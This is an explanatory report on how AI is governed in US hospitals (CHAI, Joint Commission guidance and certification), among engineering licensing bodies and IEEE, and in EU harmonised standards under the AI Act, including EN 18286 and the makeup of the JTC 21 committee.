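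The plan ran into practical problems. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations meeting in Las Vegas were still asking who the labs' customers would be, who would pay, and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year. The Biden administration had also taken up the idea, partly because the FDA lacked the staff to review so many products. When the deputy health secretary announced a national network of labs that September, Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he did not know what the announcement meant.

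CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025. Anderson says this was because hospitals turned out to care more about monitoring the tools they already had than about tests before purchase. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. That expense is a good reason to help hospitals with monitoring, since a tool can pass a test and get worse later, but not to give up on shared testing, which would save each hospital some of that money.

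CHAI announced the change only in June 2025, when it introduced several "assurance resource providers", most of them companies that sell software for managing AI inside a hospital. Such software does not replace an independent test, though Anderson described the shift as one of "naming conventions". One partner, BeeKeeper AI, came closer to the original idea by offering to run different vendors' heart-failure algorithms on anonymised patient data from two medical schools.

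CHAI presented these companies to its members as vetted partners. If any of them also share revenue with CHAI, CHAI earns more when hospitals take its advice. In February 2026, CHAI asked the companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

### The guidance of September 2025

The Joint Commission had started the work on its own. In September 2024 it met with groups from across healthcare, and it later surveyed its accredited hospitals about what they would find useful and compared existing frameworks. In June 2025 it announced its partnership with CHAI, which aimed to spread good practice to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations, according to the Joint Commission (2025). The two organisations published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* three months later. *RUAIH* describes this process but names no individual drafters and includes no declarations of interest,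 so outsiders cannot tell which hospital or vendor a given sentence came from.

The guidance has seven elements:

| Element | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Give a team with technical expertise responsibility for choosing and overseeing AI tools, and keep the hospital's board informed |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data, tell patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant |
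| Data security | Encrypt data, restrict access, and consider contract terms that limit what vendors may do with the data |
| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep checking it, more often if it informs clinical decisions |
| Safety reporting | Report AI-related safety events voluntarily and confidentially to an independent organisation |
| Risk and bias | Find out whether the developer tested the tool on similar patients, and audit it for bias |
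| Education and training | Teach staff about AI in general and about the limits of the tools they use |

Ella's hospital, whose AI system recommended the unusual chemotherapy dose, should therefore have asked the vendor how it tested the system, and should have checked the system often because its output directly affects treatment. But the guidance sets no error rate at which a hospital should stop using a tool. If two hospitals found the same fault, one could switch the tool off and the other could keep using it, and both could say they had followed the guidance.

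Much of the wording is similarly loose. Most duties say what a hospital "should" do, often "when possible" or "as appropriate", and CHAI (2025) invited hospitals to interpret the text flexibly. Palmieri and colleagues were surprised by how firm the text seems about telling patients that AI is used, since doctors do not ask for consent to every device they use. They add that the words "appropriate" and "relevant" leave the hard questions open. A small clinic needs some of this flexibility, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

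The element on reporting is voluntary, partly because the drafters worried about a "stifling regulatory burden" on innovation. Vendors presumably share that worry, but confidentiality also makes hospitals more willing to admit mistakes. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Voluntary reports can reveal new kinds of failure but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many hospitals did not report.

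The drafters also recommended their own products. They said hospitals should consider the Joint Commission's framework for health data, and they called CHAI's model card "a great way" to collect information on bias. The card, which set out the minimum disclosure that vendors and hospitals had agreed on, thus became the suggested way for hospitals to question vendors.

### What the certificate covers

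In June 2026 the Joint Commission began to certify organisations for responsible use of AI. The certificate is voluntary, and organisations that the Joint Commission does not accredit can apply too, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Applicants have to meet standards in five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and evaluating safety and performance; and transparency, education and training. A few days earlier CHAI had published playbooks with more detailed advice on how to get there. The Joint Commission's leaders say that the programme suits small rural clinics as well as major health systems, according to Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*

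Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, was the first organisation to pass and announced its certificate in July. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked a tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything related to it, including the vendor contract, the data the network had used to evaluate it and its risk rating. The assessor then asked staff how they used the tool, and whether they followed it without question or did not know it existed. An emergency nurse answered that its output was one more data point, like a white blood cell count.

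By Klein's account, a hospital could not pass this inspection just by adopting a policy. But the Joint Commission does not certify the tools, and the law firm Hooper Lundy notes that it also does not assess whether particular uses are appropriate. An assessor can confirm that a hospital tested its sepsis alarm without judging whether the alarm is good enough. A well-run process should eventually catch a bad tool, but a small hospital could follow every step and still miss one, for the statistical reason above.

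By early December 2026, no second organisation seems to have announced earning the certificate, although the Joint Commission had planned to offer it to more than 22,000 organisations. Six months is a short time for a new programme, so this is not yet a sign of failure. There is no public evidence that the review made Hackensack Meridian drop or restrict a tool. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that the network had been refining its AI governance for years, so the certificate may mostly have recognised what it already did.

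### Accreditation and payment

The Joint Commission could have put the same expectations into its accreditation manual. Palmieri and colleagues explain that hospitals need to meet accreditation requirements to bill public and private insurers. A hospital can also qualify for Medicare through another accreditor or a state inspection, but it must pass one of these reviews. Ignoring the AI guidance means forgoing a certificate that almost no other hospital has, while losing accreditation could deprive a hospital of much of its income. Accreditors also return for regular inspections, so a requirement in the manual would reach the hospitals least interested in AI safety, which are unlikely to volunteer for a certificate.

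The Joint Commission, by contrast, roughly halved the number of requirements in its hospital accreditation programme in the same period, and a new chapter on AI would have worked against that effort.

Many hospitals would also have struggled to comply. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that a small community hospital has the expertise or money for an independent bias audit. The best-known figures on current practice come from a January 2025 paper in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues, based on the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospitals' information technology. Among hospitals that used AI or other predictive models, 61% reported testing them for accuracy on their own data and 44% reported testing them for bias. A hospital could answer yes even if it had tested a model only once and done it poorly. The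 survey predates the guidance by two years, so hospitals may test more now. In 2023, though, an accreditation rule that required local bias testing would have put more than half of the hospitals using these models in breach.

The Joint Commission could have started by requiring hospitals to keep a list of their AI tools and name someone responsible for each one, which almost any hospital can do. It could have left bias audits to large hospitals or shared labs.

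For now the guidance is more likely to matter in court, as evidence of reasonable care. Palmieri and colleagues expect doctors to cite it to argue that the hospital is responsible for an AI tool. That would be difficult for hospitals that cannot afford to comply, although courts may consider their limited resources.

The American College of Radiology, which already ran a voluntary recognition scheme, launched an accreditation programme in December 2026 that evaluates how imaging facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the programme will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027.

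### The "cartel" dispute

Two weeks after the guidance came out, the Trump administration began criticizing CHAI. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, told Politico that it could become a "cartel" that startups felt they had to join. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned of a "regulatory cartel" in a social media post on 8 October 2025, according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review.

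O'Neill and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, made the charge most fully in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They argued that established technology companies and large hospital systems had built CHAI, perhaps to undercut new competitors, and that the Biden administration had given it the power to regulate startups. They also objected that Biden appointees had sat on CHAI's board while the health department was planning outside audits of AI developers, with CHAI as a top candidate to conduct them.

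Julie Yoo, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, made a similar complaint. She wrote that big corporations have an incentive to seize the market "under the guise of safety", and that extra reviews of startups' intellectual property slow innovation. Her economic reasoning is sound. If a lab charged $100,000 for a test, the fee would take a tenth of the yearly revenue of a startup that earns $1 million, but a negligible share of Microsoft's. A lab at a hospital that develops its own AI might also be testing a competitor's product. But Yoo's firm has a financial interest too, because it profits when startups sell more with fewer checks.

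Anderson replied in a letter to members that CHAI "has no regulatory mission or role". He told Gizmodo that 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were startups, which joined to learn what hospitals want to buy. He thinks hospitals are right to ask how a vendor trained a model, because they and their doctors are ultimately liable for its use.

The officials' charge is partly true. The two federal officials sat on the board, and in January 2025 the health department cited CHAI's *JAMA* proposal in a plan that raised the possibility of rules to encourage private testing. If the labs had opened and such rules had pushed hospitals to buy only tested products, CHAI's members would have had real power over their competitors. But neither official had a vote, both had left the board six months before the plan appeared, and CHAI never had the authority to approve or block a product. O'Neill himself stressed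 to Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority.

Calling CHAI a cartel overstates the evidence. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to fix prices, restrict supply or shut out rivals. O'Neill and Makary named no startup that CHAI had shut out. They promised not to fund assurance labs after CHAI had abandoned its plan for such labs.

Microsoft and Amazon both left the coalition around this time. Fierce Healthcare attributes their departure to the officials' attack. The order of events is less clear in STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025), which reported on 10 October that Amazon had not renewed its membership and Microsoft was reviewing its own. Neither company linked its decision to the administration, but both sell to the federal government and would have had reason not to mention a link. According to Anderson, no hospital or other care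 provider left.

CHAI's later actions also fit badly with the theory that large companies used it to keep startups out. Product testing was the obvious way to exclude a competitor, and CHAI gave up its national plan for it. The guidance and the certificate put most of the work on hospitals, and no outside body has to examine the products. This suits vendors of every size, so it is more plausible to suspect the whole industry of influencing CHAI than to suspect a plot by its largest firms. But nobody has shown that vendors asked CHAI to drop the labs, and Anderson's claim that hospitals wanted something else could be true.

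Others have taken up parts of the original plan. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller lab to validate AI tools for cardiovascular disease, and several states are setting up sandboxes, supervised schemes for trying out healthcare AI. In December 2026 Anderson argued that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Assurance labs would have supplied some of that proof.

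## What do engineering bodies expect of engineers who use AI?

Engineering bodies have mostly dealt with AI by applying an old rule, that engineers are responsible for any document they seal. In the United States, engineers who design public works such as bridges and water plants generally need a state licence, and they stamp their drawings and reports with a personal seal. State licensing boards can discipline engineers who seal work they did not control.

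### Responsible charge

Engineers may seal only work of which they were in "responsible charge". The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, publishes a model law that states can copy. It used to define responsible charge briefly, as direct control and personal supervision of the work. In August 2025 NCEES adopted a longer definition, which the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services (2025) had circulated before the vote. The engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and has four duties:

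- to have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and when finished;
- to know the project's scope, needs, limitations and special requirements personally;
- to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show proficiency;
- to accept full responsibility.

A committee had proposed the change to make the term consistent across NCEES's model texts, and its rationale did not mention AI. But the second duty is especially useful when AI drafts a calculation. Suppose a floor beam resting on two supports spans 6 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The largest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam has to be, is

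M = wL²/8 = 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kilonewton-metres

where w is the load per metre and L the span. If an AI tool took a span of 5 metres from an outdated drawing, it would get 31.25, about 31% too low, with perfect arithmetic. An engineer who only rechecked the sums would miss the error, while one who knew the building would notice the wrong span.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary association, takes a stricter view of when the engineer must be involved. According to its *Responsible Charge*, the engineer takes part from conception to completion, and reviewing drawings without having been involved in the design is not enough. This standard is awkward to apply to a tool that produces a complete draft in seconds. The most workable reading is that the engineer should set the constraints before the tool starts and then test the draft against them.

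### What the state boards ask for

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at the same meeting. Its board of directors, eight licensed engineers and surveyors, proposed the text with a two-sentence rationale. NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025) records 254 delegates from 67 of the 69 member boards. They approved the statement on the consent agenda, a group of motions passed in a single vote. Any board could ask to discuss a motion separately, and boards did so for six motions but not for the AI statement.

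Under the statement, engineers must check AI outputs independently before using them and must not use AI to work outside their competence. They "should" document methods, data sources and assumptions. The statement also asks state boards to write their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to licensees in January 2026 but told them in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) that it was not part of Idaho law.

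The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors had already concluded that it needed no new rules. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool and refers engineers to existing rules on competence, confidentiality and work they seal. Guidelines from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) require more. Engineers must be able to reproduce an AI program's output without AI, verify the data they put in, and keep records of inputs, processing methods and checks.

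Both boards tied their advice to rules they already enforce, which gives it more force than the NCEES statement has. A board may be unable to punish an engineer for ignoring a guideline, but it can punish one for sealing work without responsible charge, and the missing records would help prove the violation.

North Carolina's reproduction requirement suits the beam calculation, which takes a minute by hand, but it suits design searches less well. An AI tool might compare a million layouts for a roof truss and propose the lightest. No engineer could repeat that search unaided, but an engineer could check that the chosen truss carries its loads, because checking a design is often much easier than finding it. The guideline could rule out some of the most valuable uses of AI if read literally, so the NCEES requirement of an independent check seems better.

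Monica Gilmore, who runs Mississippi's board, wrote in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that engineers will answer for anything they have sealed, but asked, "Is that accountability enough?" Accountability gives engineers a strong reason to check, but it doesn't make them good at spotting errors in fluent, professional-looking work.

### Case 24-02

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. It worked through an example in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

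Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, must write a report for a client on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data. Engineer A must also prepare the client's plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired, and Engineer A is not a confident writer.

Engineer A puts the client's information into an AI program, which drafts the report. Engineer A then checks key facts against journal articles, searches online for copied phrases, makes small edits and seals the draft. For the plans, Engineer A uses a new AI drafting tool without previous experience of it, and gives the output only a cursory review. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people had written it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features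 that local regulations require. Engineer A has not mentioned AI to the client.

The panel asked whether it was ethical to use AI for the report, whether it was ethical to use AI for the plans, and whether Engineer A had a duty to tell the client.

The panel's answer on the report was "partly ethical, and partly unethical". Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text about as carefully as an intern's draft, so the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out technical citations. The panel reasoned that putting data into an "open-source" interface amounted to making it public. But confidentiality depends on where the data go, which the panel confused with whether the software is open source. Open-source software can run on an engineer's own computer and send nothing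 out, while a closed commercial service may store everything a user types.

On the plans, the panel found that using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge. It compared the tool to an intern and said the engineer should outline the constraints, challenge the result and understand it before accepting it. The panel drew on two of its older opinions. In 1990 it had allowed engineers to seal documents prepared with computer-aided drafting. In 1998 it had condemned an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as making highway design as easy as clicking a mouse, then offered design services without experience in the field. Engineer A knew the field, unlike the engineer in the 1998 case, but did not check the work.

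The panel contradicted itself on disclosure. In its discussion, it wrote that AI had shaped both documents so fundamentally that the duty to credit other people's work warranted telling the client. In its conclusion, it found no duty to disclose AI use unless the contract required it, and advised engineers only to "consider" doing so. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), the version in the society's magazine, repeats both passages. An engineer who didn't disclose AI use and a client who objected could therefore both cite the panel's opinion.

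NSPE cannot take away a licence, and the panel said it was not addressing legal questions that might arise in other settings. But the panel found that Engineer A had violated licensure law, and a state board could find the same under its own rules.

### Civil engineers and the British bodies

In Policy Statement 573 (ASCE, 2024), the American Society of Civil Engineers holds that civil engineers must keep responsibility for their projects, that AI cannot be accountable, and that it cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The society's Task Committee on Artificial Intelligence approved the statement in February 2024, its Public Policy and Practice Committee in May, and its Board of Direction in July. The statement gives no method for checking an AI tool's work. An article in the society's magazine (ASCE, 2025) is more specific about the dangers, such as engineers relying on AI to take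 on work beyond their technical competence.

Like the American Medical Association's policies, this position protects both the public and the profession's work. The federation Engineers Europe takes much the same position in its *Advice Note on AI* (2026), which says that engineers remain responsible for the final decision and that work done with AI has to meet the same ethical and safety standards as any other work.

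The British approach is more general. The Engineering Council, which keeps the national registers of engineers and technicians, writes a Statement of Ethical Principles with the Royal Academy of Engineering. They first issued it in 2005 and revised it in 2017 (IGEM, *Engineering council publishes updated Statement of Ethical Principles*, 2026). The Engineering Council (2026) announced the latest edition on 23 February, after consulting engineers and specialists in applied ethics. The council's chief executive explained through the Royal Academy of Engineering that a new fifth principle covers responsibility for the future of technology and engineering's long-term effects on society and the environment.

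A principle this broad would rarely be enough to determine whether an engineer had checked an AI-drafted plan properly. But it can be enforced indirectly, because it underpins the codes of conduct of the institutions that the Engineering Council licenses, and those institutions can discipline engineers who break their codes.

The Engineering Council also ran a working group on AI with the Science Council and the Society for the Environment. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) welcomes appropriate use of AI by students and applicants for registration. The group's remit was registration and the recognition of degree programmes, so the report is more about how people become engineers than how they check a design.

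### How IEEE makes a standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a worldwide professional association that also publishes technical standards, including the one Wi-Fi is based on. Its standards describe products and processes, so they can guide people whose work doesn't require a licensed engineer's seal.

An IEEE standard begins with a project authorization request, a form that states the standard's proposed scope, its purpose and who has a stake in it. A committee from one of IEEE's technical societies sponsors the request, and IEEE's standards board decides whether to approve it. A working group then drafts the standard.

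When the draft is ready, a separate group votes on it. IEEE sorts these voters into categories, such as producers and users of the technology, to stop any one from dominating. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no must approve. Suppose 80 people in a group of 100 return ballots and 10 of them abstain. The draft then needs 53 of the remaining 70 votes, so 18 opponents can block it.

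Opponents have to explain what changes would satisfy them. The drafters have to respond to every comment, but they can reject one if they give a reason. They then send the changes and any unresolved objections back to the voters, who can change their votes. Finally, the standards board checks that the drafters followed the procedure.

In IEEE projects with individual voting, each person has one vote and is supposed to exercise independent judgement, though participants must disclose their affiliations. In projects with corporate voting, which IEEE calls the entity method, each company, university or agency has one vote, however many people it sends.

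Individual voting makes it easier for academics and independent critics to take part. It also gives an advantage to a company that can pay many employees to join. In the example above, 18 employees of one company could block the draft, while under corporate voting they would share one vote. IEEE prohibits dominance by a single interest, and disclosure makes a shared employer fairly easy to spot, but consultants who share a client are harder to identify.

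### IEEE 7000

IEEE used individual voting for IEEE 7000, a standard for handling ethical concerns during system design. The project began in 2016, and IEEE published the standard in 2021. A team that follows it first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. The team asks those people which values are at stake, ranks the values, and turns them into requirements engineers can build and test. It then designs the system to reduce risks to those values, and keeps the process open to scrutiny.

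The company that made Engineer A's report-writing program could have used this process. Interviews with engineers and their clients would probably have shown that they valued confidentiality. The company could have turned that value into a requirement that client data never leave the engineer's computer, and tested whether the program met it. Engineer A would then have been less likely to disclose client data by using the program.

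But IEEE 7000 sets no minimum level of privacy or safety. The company could instead have ranked convenience above confidentiality, recorded its reasons and released the same program.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted the standard in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, which makes it easier for buyers around the world to cite it in contracts. Its use by developers is hard to measure because they can follow it without telling anyone. There seems to be no public case of a company delaying or cancelling a product because of it.

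The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) doubts that voluntary standards can protect the public. When the White House's Office of Management and Budget suggested in a draft memorandum that federal agencies use voluntary standards for AI, NSPE objected that developers could then build systems without considering public safety. It asked for third-party verification with a licensed engineer in responsible charge.

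### Where licence discipline stops

Licensing boards do punish engineers. In a 16-minute closed session in March 2025, three members of Wisconsin's engineering section approved orders in 20 cases, issued nine warnings and closed five other cases, according to minutes published by the state's Department of Safety and Professional Services. The session was presumably short because staff had prepared the cases and negotiated settlements beforehand.

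Boards depend heavily on complaints. Clinton Campbell Jr., a public member of Arizona's board, writes in the NCEES newsletter that many complaints are about delays or costs and involve no misconduct. In some states, the law now limits a board to the allegations in the complaint, even when its investigators find other problems. If a client complained only about a missing dimension, such a board might be unable to pursue the engineer's unchecked use of AI on the rest of the plans.

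A larger gap is the industrial exemption, under which many states do not require a licence for people who design products as employees of a manufacturer. Most American engineers have no licence. An engineer who designs a multi-storey car park needs one, but an engineer who designs a car's brakes may not. The usual justification is that the company is liable for what it sells. Some engineers want to revisit the exemption, and the Louisiana Engineering Society appointed a subcommittee to explore its state's version (LES, 2025).

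Most people who build AI software are also outside the licensing system, since states rarely require an engineering licence for programming. In Case 24-02, a board could discipline Engineer A for failing to notice that safety features were missing, but the people who built the tool that omitted them would have no licence to revoke.

### Should AI developers need a licence?

In September 2023, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted the position that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure (NSPE, 2023). The current version adds people who deploy such systems. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical guidance, NSPE asked that each AI project have a licensed engineer or certified person with authority to approve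 or reject its methods.

That authority is the best argument for licensing. A manager can overrule an ordinary employee who thinks a system is unsafe. If the law required a seal, the manager would need a licensed engineer to approve the system, and any engineer who approved it too easily would risk losing their licence.

A gas disaster in Massachusetts in September 2018 supports the argument. Workers near Lawrence replaced an old gas main under a plan that failed to account for the pressure sensors still attached to it. The sensors registered falling pressure in the abandoned pipe, so the system pumped in more gas. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than a hundred buildings. Massachusetts had exempted this utility work from approval by a licensed engineer. Federal investigators recommended ending the exemption, and the state did so before the end of the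 year. A competent reviewer would have known to look for the mistake, but might still have missed it.

Reviewers of AI systems have less settled knowledge to draw on. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field was too immature for a licence to assure safe software. NCEES introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. The low number is weak evidence against compulsory licensing, because few programmers will sit an exam for a licence they don't need.

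The pace of change is a more serious problem. NCEES updates the content of its Fundamentals of Engineering exam every six to eight years. On that schedule, an AI exam written in 2020 would have predated ChatGPT and might still be in use in 2026. The model law also normally requires four years of experience after an accredited degree, and under its companion rules, a licensed engineer should preferably supervise that experience. Few licensed engineers work on AI, but boards may consider experience under an unlicensed supervisor, a provision NCEES delegates voted to keep in 2025.

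Responsible charge would also be hard to apply to a large general-purpose model. Hundreds of people may work on one, and none of them can fully explain why it gives a particular answer. An engineer who sealed such a model would be vouching for behavior that no one fully understands. A narrower seal might be feasible, certifying only that the company had run specified tests and met specified limits, but someone would first have to decide on those tests and limits.

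NSPE also has an interest in the outcome, because a licensing requirement would create work for its members. Its argument is still strong for AI that controls things engineers already know how to check. If software sets the chlorine dose at a water plant, a licensed engineer can specify a safe range and require a separate device that shuts off the supply if the dose leaves that range. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot with millions of uses that its developers did not foresee.

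The Engineering Council's *Engage newsletter* (2026) reports that BCS, the British professional body for computing, favours registering AI professionals. Most British engineers can practise without registration. A similarly voluntary register of AI developers would be easier to introduce than an American-style licence, but a developer struck off it could keep building the same systems.

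## Who writes the European Union's technical standards for AI?

The European Union has put legal duties on the companies that supply AI rather than licensing the people who build it. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets its most demanding rules for high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, use suitable data, make sure people can oversee it, and keep it accurate and secure. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and a voluntary code of practice.

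The AI Act leaves much of the detail open. For example, it requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but does not define how much risk that is. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which private organisations write at the European Commission's request. The Union has legislated this way since 1985, mainly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights as well. Unlike how fast a toy burns, how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool is not something a laboratory can measure.

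### EN 18286, step by step

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management, the way a company organises its work so that its products are reliably good. It took legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission's request.

In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. These are two private associations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The Commission left out ETSI, the third organisation that can write harmonised standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The Commission amended the request in 2025, after the Act had passed. Its published answers to common questions list ten subjects for the standards: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human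 oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a system meets the law.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts apply to join through their national standards body. The committee's second working group, which is led by Small Business Standards, an association for small firms, was responsible for EN 18286. Experts in a working group speak for themselves and their employers, and try to reach consensus on the text.

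European Commission officials attend as observers. Seven had registered by February 2026, when the Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They explain the law and point out where a draft conflicts with it, but they don't write or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

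In the autumn of 2025, the draft of EN 18286 became the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. Anyone in a member country could comment through the national standards body until 22 January 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies, could also comment.

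The national standards bodies then held a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to the standard's catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Trade unions and consumer groups could try to persuade the national bodies but could not vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

A harmonised standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the Union's gazette. For earlier laws, the Commission used the consultancy EY to assess draft standards. EY also had several people in JTC 21, and the Commission decided to rely on its own staff for AI. Their checklist covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether the tests are reproducible, and whether the requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is hard to apply to a quality management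 standard, which by definition concerns the company.

The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The European Parliament or a member state can still object to the standard, and the Commission could then restrict or withdraw the citation.

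### What the standard requires and what a company gains

EN 18286 sets out how companies can meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The company selling the hiring software would need written procedures for testing it before and after release, managing its data, monitoring it once customers use it and reporting serious incidents. It would also have to assign responsibilities to managers and staff. The standard applies to every sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle.

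These requirements are about process. They can force a company to find out how many qualified applicants its software wrongly rejects, but they don't set a maximum. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, and that this makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A good process is still useful, because a company has to test its product before it can fix it.

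Companies don't have to use the standard. If they do, the law presumes that they comply with the duties the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Medical guidelines usually have a weaker effect in American courts. A company that doesn't use the standard has to demonstrate compliance another way.

The presumption covers only the legal duties that an annex to the standard matches to its clauses. Following EN 18286 therefore does not create a presumption that the hiring software is accurate or that people can oversee it properly. Those gaps matter because suppliers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. If the remaining standards are easy to satisfy, the product may still go on sale without an outside inspection.

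### The unfinished standards

EN 18286 still seems to be the only standard that the Commission has cited for the Act. In December 2025, when EN 18286 was out for enquiry, ETUC reported that most of the others were further behind:

| Subject | State in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Drafters were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Public enquiry expected to start on 23 January 2026 |
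| Accuracy and robustness | Public enquiry expected to start on 11 February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Drafters were rewriting the text after the Commission found that it did not yet qualify for citation |
| Conformity assessment | A relaunched team hoped to start the enquiry by February 2026 |
| Datasets and bias | No complete working drafts yet; the group on datasets needed more contributions |

Risk management is arguably the most important of these. The hiring software might wrongly reject 4% of qualified applicants without a disability and 7% of those with one. A company could follow EN 18286 faithfully, record both figures and report them to its managers, but the managers would still have no agreed way to decide whether the gap was acceptable. The risk management standard could supply one, or it might list steps for companies to take and leave the decision to them. Kris Shrishak of the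 Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could tick every box and still cause the harm.

The standard on human oversight should clarify what an employer's recruiter must be able to see and do before rejecting an applicant on the software's advice. A recruiter who sees only a score has little basis for judging that advice, though experiments are needed to determine whether human oversight catches many errors.

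If the standards remain delayed or prove inadequate, the Commission can write substitutes called common specifications. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so yet, though it might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

### Two counts of the committee

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so there are two competing estimates of who they are.

Corporate Europe Observatory made the first estimate around the end of 2024, mostly from LinkedIn. Its researchers searched for profiles that mentioned JTC 21, added people whom others described as taking part, and found a few more through sources such as conference speaker profiles. Of the 143 people they identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives were European,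 but most European firms had only one person there, while Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees.

The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list missed over a quarter of them. The researchers also could not confirm that everyone on the list was a member. There is an obvious bias in who mentions the committee online, although the researchers saw no reason to expect one. Consultants gain much more than civil servants from advertising that they help write the rules, because it can win them clients.

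The second estimate comes from a questionnaire that the committee's Inclusiveness task group, led by ETUC, sent out in March 2025. The group asked members about their country, gender, experience and the interests they represent, among other things. According to the European Commission, the results show that more than half of the experts come from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or are independent. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's summary gives neither the number of replies nor the response rate. If employees of large companies were less likely to answer than other members, the questionnaire would have undercounted them.

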